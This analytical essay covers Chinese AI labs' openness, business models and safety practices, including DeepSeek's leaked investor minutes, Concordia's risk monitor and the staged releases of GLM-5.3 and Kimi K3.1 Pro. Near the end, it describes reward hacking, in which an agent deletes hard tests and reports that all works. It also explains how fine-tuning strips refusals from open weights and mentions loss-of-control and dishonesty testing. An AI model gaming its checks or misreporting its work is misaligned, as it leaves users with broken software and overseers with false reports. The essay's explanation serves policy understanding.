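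Separately from the two trips, Chang Che interviewed Zhang Chi for *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Zhang worked on mathematics at ByteDance's AI division from 2025 to 2026 and then became a professor at Peking University. Che asked whether managers told staff every day that they had to beat OpenAI. Zhang described a fairly relaxed office with a two-hour break for naps. He said the pressure was implicit and came from benchmarks, because a poor score could hurt an employee's evaluation. He also said that matching the American models was good enough, as long as his team was not "too far behind".

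Zhang thought the division's leaders wanted one of the best models in the world. He considered being first in China more realistic, but didn't think ByteDance had achieved even that. Other laboratories probably fear the company more for its money and users than for its models. Zhang felt no government pressure over the direction of research and said the company's main goal was to catch up. He also believed the gap with the United States was growing.

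All of this fits commercial competition and an effort to catch up much better than it fits an existential race. But Zhang is only one source, and he said the teams responsible for ByteDance's main models were under much greater pressure than his.

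## DeepSeek and the reasons Chinese labs publish their models

The researchers Lambert met admired DeepSeek's research, which they could study closely because DeepSeek publishes papers and code as well as model weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely explains why the company publishes so much. He gives his reasons at length in a press interview from July 2024, when few people abroad had heard of him, and in the leaked minutes of a May 2026 meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

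### The 2024 interview

Waves, part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, conducted the interview, and ChinaTalk translated it. DeepSeek's money then came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company had just set off a price war with a model whose new design cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual level. Waves asked what would stop rivals from copying the design.

Liang replied that closed technology gives only temporary protection when a field is changing this fast, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that had learned to invent things. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed releases.

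Liang also had a national reason for publishing. He said Chinese firms had waited thirty years for better hardware and software to arrive from elsewhere, and it was time for China to contribute. He attributed Nvidia's lead to a whole Western technical community that could see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chipmakers had only second-hand information. A strong technical community at home mattered more to him than keeping secrets. His openness was therefore partly strategic even in 2024, though he meant it more to help Chinese technology catch up than to increase DeepSeek's profits.

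### Whether the 2026 minutes are genuine

The news site ChainCatcher dates the investor meeting to mid-May 2026. The minutes began to circulate in July. A Chinese copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions. The state-owned outlet Yicai reported the transcript's contents anyway, and Reuters repeated them in *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, published by The Standard.

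The meeting almost certainly took place. A source had described it to the South China Morning Post weeks before the leak. ChainCatcher had also described an investor who introduced himself at length and then asked three long questions. A very similar speaker appears in the minutes, where he compares DeepSeek to a banyan tree and talks for so long that Liang has to ask what the second question was. According to Fan and Li's sources, DeepSeek then suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. Forged minutes might have made him just as angry, but he could have denied them.

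The minutes are good evidence for arguments that Liang repeats at length, but not for any single phrase. The text has gaps, garbled product names and asterisks in place of one company's name. Liang's estimates of how far China trails the United States range from six months to two years within a few sentences. ChainCatcher says the meeting used Tencent's software, while a speaker in the minutes mentions a Zoom chat window. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Koutian Wu (2026) annotated an English version in which Liang at one point defends "not open-sourcing". Wu suspected a transcription error, and the Chinese copy does have "open source" there.

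If the remarks are genuine, Liang spoke fairly freely. The host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, and Liang said that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, which he is unlikely to have said in public. ChainCatcher reports that DeepSeek had already chosen most of the investors, so he had less need to win them over. He still had reason to reassure people investing in a company that gives away its main product.

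### What Liang told the investors

Liang first said that DeepSeek's vision required openness and that he could not organise a team without that vision. He said another company, whose name was replaced with asterisks, also released models openly but seemed to do so because it had to.

Liang's commercial argument is that restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI, and he counted open source as a form of restraint. AI might eventually account for 10% of the economy, he said, and nobody could keep that much for themselves. He argued that a company that aims to take 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one that aims for 1%, which will lose to one that aims for 0.1%, and so on until a company takes too little to survive.

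This only works if the rivals can make roughly the same product, because a company with a model that nobody could match would not have to worry about a cheaper competitor. Liang does not expect any company to have such a model. He thinks companies will differ mainly in cost, timing and user experience, which is close to his 2024 claim that closed technology protects a lead only briefly.

His promise was slightly weaker this time. In 2024 he ruled out closed releases, but in the minutes he says DeepSeek will release models openly and that its strongest model will "probably" be among them. Given the quality of the transcript, one cautious word is not much evidence that he was changing his mind.

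### What DeepSeek gives away and what it keeps

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, with its weights, a paper on how the team trained it and a set of smaller models. R1 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian researchers for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, asked the team why it had chosen that licence. He told Grace Shao in Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that the team wanted other developers to distil R1, which means training their own models on its answers. He said others knew the training method by then but lacked the data.

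Chinese developers usually hold back their data. Liang told the investors that data was worth almost half of a model, and that half of his most important researchers were labelling it. A competitor that downloads DeepSeek's weights therefore gets a finished model without much of what it would need to build the next one. Wang added that DeepSeek still has many secrets about how it runs its models so cheaply.

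Competitors still benefit from what DeepSeek does publish. According to Wang, DeepSeek's GRPO is now the industry's most widely used reinforcement learning method, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a very similar architecture to DeepSeek's models, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 borrows many components from them. Liang said he would help Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's results if they got stuck. Since these companies publish too, DeepSeek can learn from their improvements.

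### Earning money from a free model

A company can give away its model's weights and still charge people who would rather not run the model themselves. The largest models need many expensive chips, so most business customers send text to DeepSeek's servers through an API, which connects their software to the model, and pay for each token (a word or part of a word).

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, states that R1's API earned $562,027 on an average day, at a profit margin of 545%. DeepSeek published those figures in early 2025 but presented the income as theoretical. It had calculated what all the tokens its servers handled in 24 hours would have earned at R1's full price. It warned that its actual revenue was much lower, because its website and app were free, its V3 model cost less than R1, and customers got a discount at night.

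The 545% is profit as a share of cost, so the cost was about $87,000 a day. That included only the rental value of the chips that answered users, not training, research or salaries. Less than a sixth of the theoretical income would have covered it, so answering users may well have been profitable, but this doesn't show that the company as a whole made money. The full theoretical income comes to about $205 million a year, and Liang told the investors in 2026 that DeepSeek would need around $1 billion to cover all its costs, including research. He thought several hundred million was possible this year.

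Liang also said that DeepSeek sets prices to earn back the price of a new server in ten months. Over five years, one of the accounting periods he mentioned, the server would bring in six times its price. This is probably why he speaks of a "sixfold profit", although one sixth of that income pays for the server. The ratio is close to that in the 2025 figures, where theoretical income was about 6.5 times cost, but those figures were based on the rental value of chips, while Liang's rule uses their purchase price.

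Liang argued that these prices leave no profit for other companies that host DeepSeek's models. He believes Alibaba or Tencent would spend several times as much as DeepSeek because they have not optimised their systems to the same degree. Suppose DeepSeek spends $1 to process some text and charges $6. A host that spends $7 would lose money by matching that price, but if DeepSeek charged $100, even a host that spent $20 could undercut it.

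Liang presented the low price as a choice. He said customers would use almost as much at double the price, and that staff cheered in the company chat when he cut one model's price by three quarters. When someone at the meeting objected that a ten-month payback was too profitable, he agreed there was room to cut prices further but didn't think this would bring in many more users. But in the example above, if DeepSeek doubled its price to $12, the host that spends $7 could enter the market. Customers may accept a higher price when they have no alternative, but open weights allow them to switch to another host. Openness therefore partly forces DeepSeek to keep its price low, even if Liang would have chosen to anyway.

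This business model's weak point is that it depends on DeepSeek staying cheaper than everyone else. A large cloud company could assign its best engineers to matching DeepSeek's prices. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek also earns nothing from businesses that run its models on their own machines.

### How Chinese companies came to release their models

Chinese programmers contributed to open-source software long before language models. Tiezhen Wang recalls that many individuals contributed to projects such as the Linux operating system, but that the rest of the world adopted few projects started by Chinese companies. Chinese cloud companies became more involved with Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many servers. He thinks AI is one of the few fields in which Chinese open-source contributors dominate. He credits better English, video calls after the pandemic, and companies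 that put open models at the centre of their business, when open source had been a side project.

Executives took longer to persuade than researchers. Training a model could cost tens of millions, so giving it away seemed crazy. Wang says that before DeepSeek's success, companies tended to release only models that were not very good. He names Alibaba's Qwen team as one of the first to see a business case for openness. Qwen gradually replaced Meta's Llama as researchers' default model, which made Alibaba's name familiar to people it might want to hire or sell to. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was a prominent sceptic of open models, but his company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in mid-2025, a few months after R1.

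### Students, careers and advertising

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen until early 2026, has said that his team published a model with 1.8 billion parameters so that students could finish their degrees. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 3.6 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of an ordinary gaming computer. A model a hundred times larger would need 360 gigabytes and several data-centre chips, which few students can get. Lin may have cared only about the students, but Alibaba also had reasons to approve the release. It cost the company little, and some of those students would start their careers already knowing Qwen.

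Publishing also benefits researchers. An academic who joins a secretive company can earn ten times as much, Wang says, but may be unable to return to a university five years later because nobody has seen their work. If the company publishes, researchers have a public record they can take to another employer, which helps the company recruit. Some companies that keep their best models closed release others mainly to keep researchers happy, which Wang compares to a staff perk. Keeping researchers happy matters particularly to Liang, who told the investors that keeping his team together was DeepSeek's only core interest.

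Open models are also cheap advertising. Moonshot used to spend tens of millions of yuan a year advertising Kimi, according to Wang, and many of the users this attracted soon left. A top score among open models attracts developers without that expense, who also report faults and adapt the model to new uses.

Meituan and Ant Group also release models. They probably have less to lose than DeepSeek, because they make their money from deliveries and payments, and outside developers may improve models the companies use themselves. This reasoning applies less well to a start-up such as MiniMax, which has no delivery business to support it.

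Publishing a model can also extend a company's reach when chips are scarce, because anyone who downloads it runs it on their own hardware. Wu Yanjun (2025) made a related case in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He praised DeepSeek for weakening the hold of those who control advanced computing power and for letting organisations install its models themselves, and he recommended that others learn from its approach.

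The government encourages open-source work. Wang mentions extra university credit for it and a Shenzhen policy that awards points towards housing for contributions on GitHub, where programmers share code. He describes the Shenzhen policy as recent, so it can't explain why DeepSeek published its models in 2024. Liang told the investors that the government would not give him a cent, but Fan and Li report that a national AI investment fund joined his first funding round. The fund's money was an investment rather than a gift, but it suggests that officials have no strong objection to a company that gives its models away.

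### A sharing ethic or a follower's strategy

Any company that is behind has good reason to publish its models. Wang says Chinese firms would have failed if they had tried to sell closed models that were worse than American ones. By publishing, they at least got attention. If this explanation is right, they should become more secretive once they have something customers will pay for and cannot get elsewhere, whereas a company that believed in sharing would keep publishing.

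Google and OpenAI became more secretive. Google published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but according to Wang, it began publishing less after seeing others profit from its work. OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret so that others could not catch up.

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. According to Zhang Chi, it isn't ahead of all its Chinese rivals, but it has so many users and so much money that it has less need for the attention an open release brings. It has released smaller models openly, including Seed-OSS in August 2025, which fits Wang's idea that releasing models is a perk for researchers. Liang told the investors that he could see no benefit to ByteDance in staying closed, but his own reasoning implies that it benefits by preventing other companies from hosting Doubao at a lower price.

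ByteDance's case suggests that openness depends less on technical rank than on whether a company needs outside attention. Alibaba has plenty of customers too, but it also sells cloud computing, and a developer who likes Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Even so, Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Moonshot and MiniMax have also become somewhat more restrictive. Wang says that Moonshot was the first to restrict commercial use in its licence and that MiniMax then went further, because other companies were making money by hosting models they had not paid to train. He expects a standard compromise within a year or two. These licences mainly limit who can profit from the models, which people can still download and study.

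DeepSeek is the best evidence that Chinese labs publish their models because they believe in sharing. According to ChinaTalk, it has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, so sudden fame did not make it more secretive. Liang says it releases the same version it runs for its own users. But DeepSeek has never had the best model in the world, so its willingness to release one is untested. Liang told the investors that he had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of the newer GB300s. Shareholders may object more to releasing models if DeepSeek ever takes the lead, especially after a stock-market listing. For now Liang can probably resist them, since the South China Morning Post's sources say he put up around 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself.

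For most Chinese companies, the follower's strategy explains publishing models better than a belief in sharing does. Liang probably believes what he says about sharing, but sharing also suits his company's position, and his conduct so far doesn't show which one leads him to publish. His openness counts against the idea that he sees himself in an existential race. Someone who believed in such a race would be unlikely to offer to teach competitors his methods, although a follower with no hope of winning might do so to keep the leader from pulling further ahead.

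### The absence of danger from a four-hour meeting

Liang described a path to AGI that includes recursive self-improvement. After today's agents, he expects models that keep learning on the job, as a new employee does. Such a model could do everything people can, including developing its own successor, and robots would come after that. He said DeepSeek already wants each model to be useful to the company's staff first, so they can build the next one faster. He expects progress to speed up but does not expect a sudden leap.

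He did not treat this as a reason to hurry. He said setbacks might delay DeepSeek by a year, but it would reach its goal if the team stayed together. His staff seldom work overtime, and he wants assigned tasks to take up no more than half their time. ChinaTalk remarks that he doesn't sound like someone racing against time, and suggests that a lab that is behind has an interest in believing there is plenty of time left.

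ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and the Chinese minutes support this. Liang said in passing that a model able to keep learning could replace everyone's labour, but did not discuss what would happen to those people. The fault he discussed most directly was that models make things up, which he considered a product problem and not a priority.

The investors' questions, which were about chips, revenue and management, partly explain this silence. A founder talking to shareholders also has little reason to discuss how his product might cause a catastrophe, although American founders have done so while raising far more money. But Liang spoke for a long time before anyone asked a question, and he chose to talk about his vision, his goodwill towards the world and machines that build their own successors. If he considered danger central to DeepSeek's work,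 he would probably have mentioned it there. ChinaTalk had similarly noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety or the stakes for humanity.

The silence does not prove that Liang considers AGI harmless, or reveal what his company does to test its models. DeepSeek signed the Chinese companies' 2024 safety pledge, and in late 2025 some of its employees joined the call in *Science* for more caution with the most advanced open models. About half a year later, Liang told investors that he would probably release his strongest model.

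## Chinese companies' safety promises, test results and release decisions

DeepSeek signed the Chinese companies' safety pledge in December 2024 but not the updated version of July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports the absence without explaining it. DeepSeek may have objected to the new text or simply stayed away, as it did from AGI-Next six months later. Signing a pledge is easy, so a company's tests and releases are better evidence of how seriously it takes the risks.

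### What the companies promised

The AI Industry Alliance, part of the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, published the 2024 pledge with 17 signatures. The companies promised to set up safety teams, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The 2025 version put slightly more emphasis on the risks of the most advanced models and on international cooperation. Thirteen Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

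AI Frontiers notes that the 2024 pledge closely follows an international one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, signed the international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

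A safety framework is useful because the company writes it before it knows what it would gain or lose by following it. If a company declares that it will never publish the weights of a model that can break into a bank without human help, outsiders can check whether it keeps its word when it builds such a model. A company with no framework can work out how much a release would be worth before deciding whether to publish the weights.

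By autumn 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, which also called compliance in the rest of the world patchy. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The Chinese signatories had therefore fallen behind, although most of these frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practices of all its peers would have scored only 54%.

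Nobody seems to have published a new count in 2026, so this finding may be out of date. A company without a framework may still do a good deal of safety work. Alibaba, for example, published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. But such a report covers what a company already does, not what it would refuse to do with a more dangerous model.

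### The Shanghai framework and Concordia's monitor

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It covers seven dangers, among them manipulation of people and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk. If a model is below both lines, in the green zone, its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. A model between the lines, in the yellow zone, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

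In the laboratory's first tests, no model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, but none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the choice of risks and methods as a sign that Chinese testing was becoming more like testing in Britain and the United States.

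The zones are clearer than Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line, because a result in the red zone has a definite consequence. But the laboratory cannot impose it on anyone else. If its testers found that an Alibaba model had crossed a red line, Alibaba itself would decide whether to stop.

Concordia has since extended the testing into a regular series. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it introduced with a report on the third quarter of 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, and others measure whether its safeguards work. Concordia combines both kinds of result into a risk index.

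A simplified risk index with invented numbers shows how this works. The index multiplies a model's score for dangerous capability by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards. A model that scores 40 and lets through 20% of harmful requests has an index of 8. If its successor scores 80 and also lets through 20%, the index doubles to 16, even though the safeguards are as good as before. If the successor lets through 40%, the index quadruples to 32. To keep the index at 8 when capability doubles, the developer would have to halve the share of harmful requests that get through, from 20% to 10%.

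American models had the strongest safeguards in the 2025 results. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary, reports that on one safeguard test, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 on every safeguard test. No Chinese family did, but neither did Google's Gemini, so nationality is only part of the explanation.

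Concordia also used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model makes statements it has reason to believe are false. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do or has just done. This is a reasonable proxy, but a model could be honest in a short test and still act against instructions during a long task.

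Concordia AI has published two updates in 2026. Its report on the first quarter, published on 29 May, mainly found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That is plausible, because developers have more incentive to fix failures that people can see. Anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the developer can then train the next version to refuse, but a user may never notice that a model hid a shortcut it took during a long task.

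On 12 August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, between the two reports. If the new version uses harder or different tests, some of the rise may come from the change in method. Some of the rise is probably real, because the best models became much better at hacking over those months. Both findings describe the models as a group, so they are not evidence that Chinese models had become riskier than American ones.

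Concordia AI works to get people to take AI risk seriously, so it is useful that CAICT, a state body, found a similar weakness. CAICT tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported that winter.

### Official tests and censorship

Chinese companies can ignore Concordia's monitor, but they cannot legally launch a model that fails the Cyberspace Administration's tests. In an article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville objects to talk of a shared Chinese and Western concern for safety because of what those tests contain. The first risk on the regulator's list is violation of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, which one of the bodies that drafted the standard helped to write, shows what the regulator means by this. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state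 power, and public artwork as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". Political control also extends to training data, which developers must filter.

Colville asked a Zhipu model one of these questions, about Taiwan's democratisation, and it replied that there was no such thing. Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

His most important point is that AI may help an authoritarian government control what people know and believe, a danger that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include. If it belongs on those lists, the official tests can make a model more dangerous, because a chatbot passes them by reliably steering millions of people away from a subject.

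The best evidence that "safety" means more than censorship in China is that officials and their advisers have added other dangers to the list. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. According to the state newspaper China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. CAICT's newer safety benchmark tests for deception and loss of control as well as forbidden content, according to Concordia AI. The standards body has also written a 90-page report on the safety of agents, which Concordia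 AI describes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The reply does not show that officials give the two kinds of danger equal weight. Geopolitechs points out that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to make new binding rules and relies on annual updates of the framework to keep its influence. Developers therefore have to pass the political tests, while most official text on loss of control is advice. President Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026 included his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, at Stanford University, doubted that this showed concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. Colville is right about the regulator's priorities, but they are no reason to dismiss Chinese work on deception or self-replication, which involves different tests and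 often different people.

### The case against publishing the strongest weights

On 30 September 2026 Concordia AI published Gabriel Wagner's essay "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", about how China weighs the risks and benefits of open weights. The question had become more pressing because China's open models were now close to the best in the world. Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to the leading American models of six months earlier.

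A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask and what the model answers, and close the account of anyone who keeps trying to get round the rules. If someone finds a trick that gets past these protections, the company can change the model for every user the same day.

Screening and account checks don't apply to anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain, and a user can weaken or remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of harmful requests and obedient answers. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies will still work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that existing rules and safeguards cannot contain a model after release. The report recommends opening models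 in stages, and only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

Concordia AI has reported on Chinese papers about defending models against malicious fine-tuning and making them unlearn harmful data. A model that resisted retraining would keep some of its protection after its weights are released, but an attacker could still try one method after another in private.

Defenders of openness reply that outsiders can inspect an open model properly. A university can run thousands of tests on its own machines, look inside the network and publish what it finds without asking the developer's permission. It can also keep the exact version it tested, whereas a company may change a hosted model without telling anyone. Much independent safety research depends on this access. The advantage is smaller than with ordinary software, because a programmer can read source code line by line,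 but nobody can read a trillion parameters and find the dangerous ones. Inspection also works best before release, because a tester who finds a serious danger in an open model after that can warn people but can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

Another argument for open weights is that they spread power. A hospital or government that runs a model itself does not depend on a foreign company's prices, political sympathies or spare capacity. In July, for example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run short of computing power, according to Scientific American. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base, and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 uses DeepSeek V3.

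The argument for open weights is strongest for ordinary uses such as translation or medical records, where a moderately good model is enough. It is weaker for hacking, because criminals also gain independence from the developer. Open weights also spread power less than they appear to, since a country that builds on Qwen still needs Alibaba to produce the next version.

Chinese officials have not settled on one position on open-source AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may sort models into tiers by risk. It also says the government gains from openness because Chinese standards spread to developing countries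 and the domestic chip industry benefits.

Chinese officials have evidently considered the risks of open-weight models acceptable so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that they could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks a major security incident could change their minds. On Trivium China's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now based on a Chinese model, a position officials would give up by restricting releases. Judging by the government's conduct over COVID-19, she expects that after such an incident it would close access and not share what had happened, though the weights that caused the damage would already be abroad.

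### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu) announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while the company tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model in these skills by letting it practise cyber tasks.

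GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to work out how to use a real flaw in an attack, GLM-5.3 scored below those two but above the other models Z.ai tested. These are Z.ai's own results, but they indicate a large change since July 2025, when the Shanghai laboratory found no model above its early-warning line for cyberattacks.

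Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The best evidence for its case came from Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Requests to analyse an attack can look very much like requests to plan one, so a filter may block both, while an open model leaves that judgement to the victim.

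The delay gave defenders a two-week head start, during which partners could run the model on their own software and fix the flaws it found. That is not much time to fix thousands of flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and many organisations take longer to install the fix. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

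OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes those limits as permanent and Z.ai's as temporary. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks, so its staged release only delayed general access. It had announced the length of the delay at the start, so it is doubtful that any test result would have led it to withhold the weights. The decision still set a precedent, because a leading Chinese company had said publicly that one of its models was too dangerous to publish immediately.

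### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

In the spring, Moonshot's technicians had called safety research overrated. In October, the company announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, both from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. It kept the general coding material. The company aims not to publish weights that would push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

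This approach suits open-weight models better than refusals do. Fine-tuning can quickly undo refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the model never learned a technique, whoever fine-tunes it has to supply that knowledge. Sören Mindermann had suggested the same approach for pandemic knowledge at one of the Shanghai forums in July.

In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow down an attacker who relied on the model, but K3.1 Pro still kept about nine-tenths of the other version's score. Finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding it, so a company can't remove hacking ability entirely without making its model worse at coding. Nobody outside Moonshot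 has verified the figures.

K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, so people who download it will have a more capable hacking tool than any Moonshot had given away before. That does not break the company's rule, because the "absolute frontier" presumably includes closed American models. A model could be the best hacking tool available for download and still comply. The rule allows Moonshot's open models to become more dangerous every year as long as a closed model is ahead of them.

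A sensible argument for such a rule is that if a stronger closed model came out six months earlier, defenders have had six months to use it on their own software before attackers can download something similar. That only helps defenders who have access to the closed model. Hugging Face, a well-known company, could not get help from American models during an emergency, and a small hospital is unlikely to do better.

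### ByteDance's safety department and DeepSeek's agents

ByteDance keeps its main models closed, so it can still correct them after release. In October 2026 its AI research division, Seed, announced in an internal email that it was setting up a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* said on 13 October that Yan Lin would run it and report directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department takes over Seed's existing responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models. It will write rules for how models should behave, test and train models against those rules, and prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also plans to work with outside testers.

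Chinese reports called Seed the first leading AI laboratory in the country to set up a department of this kind. Other laboratories have mostly treated safety and alignment as part of general corporate compliance. A compliance department mainly works to satisfy the regulator, whose binding tests are mostly about content, whereas a team that reports to the head of research has a better chance of changing a model during training.

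Seed says it will give the department computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its main models, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If it keeps that promise, it will be diverting a scarce resource, since Chinese laboratories constantly complain about a shortage of chips. So far it is recruiting only ten researchers, for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

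Seed's internal explanation for its safety work was partly commercial. Seed regards safety and alignment as a core capability that determines whether companies can use a model on a large scale, and a business is unlikely to let an agent handle its payments if the agent might exceed its authority. This motive makes Seed more likely to continue the work, but also likely to focus on faults that customers notice.

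DeepSeek has a similar incentive to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent trained to repair software may be rewarded whenever the program passes its tests. If the agent finds that deleting a difficult test earns the same reward as fixing the fault, it will learn to delete tests, and customers who rely on it will get broken software along with a report that everything works. Concordia AI's briefing of 15 October 2026 included DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking.

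The work is relevant to loss of control because an agent that cheats its tests has learned to satisfy the measurement and ignore what its makers wanted. A more capable agent might cheat safety tests in the same way. Liang Wenfeng never mentions the dangers of AGI in the leaked minutes, but his company was working on a problem that safety researchers consider central. DeepSeek would need to solve it to sell reliable agents, whether or not Liang worries about catastrophe.

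### The export controls of October 2026

These companies chose their own limits, but the government had been considering stricter ones since at least June, when officials began closed-door talks about foreign access to the best Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that one option was to bar public releases altogether.

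On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans would apply to tools that generate malicious code and evade detection, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category of Chinese data), and advanced agents for places such as defence or core government systems. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, since defenders use it too.

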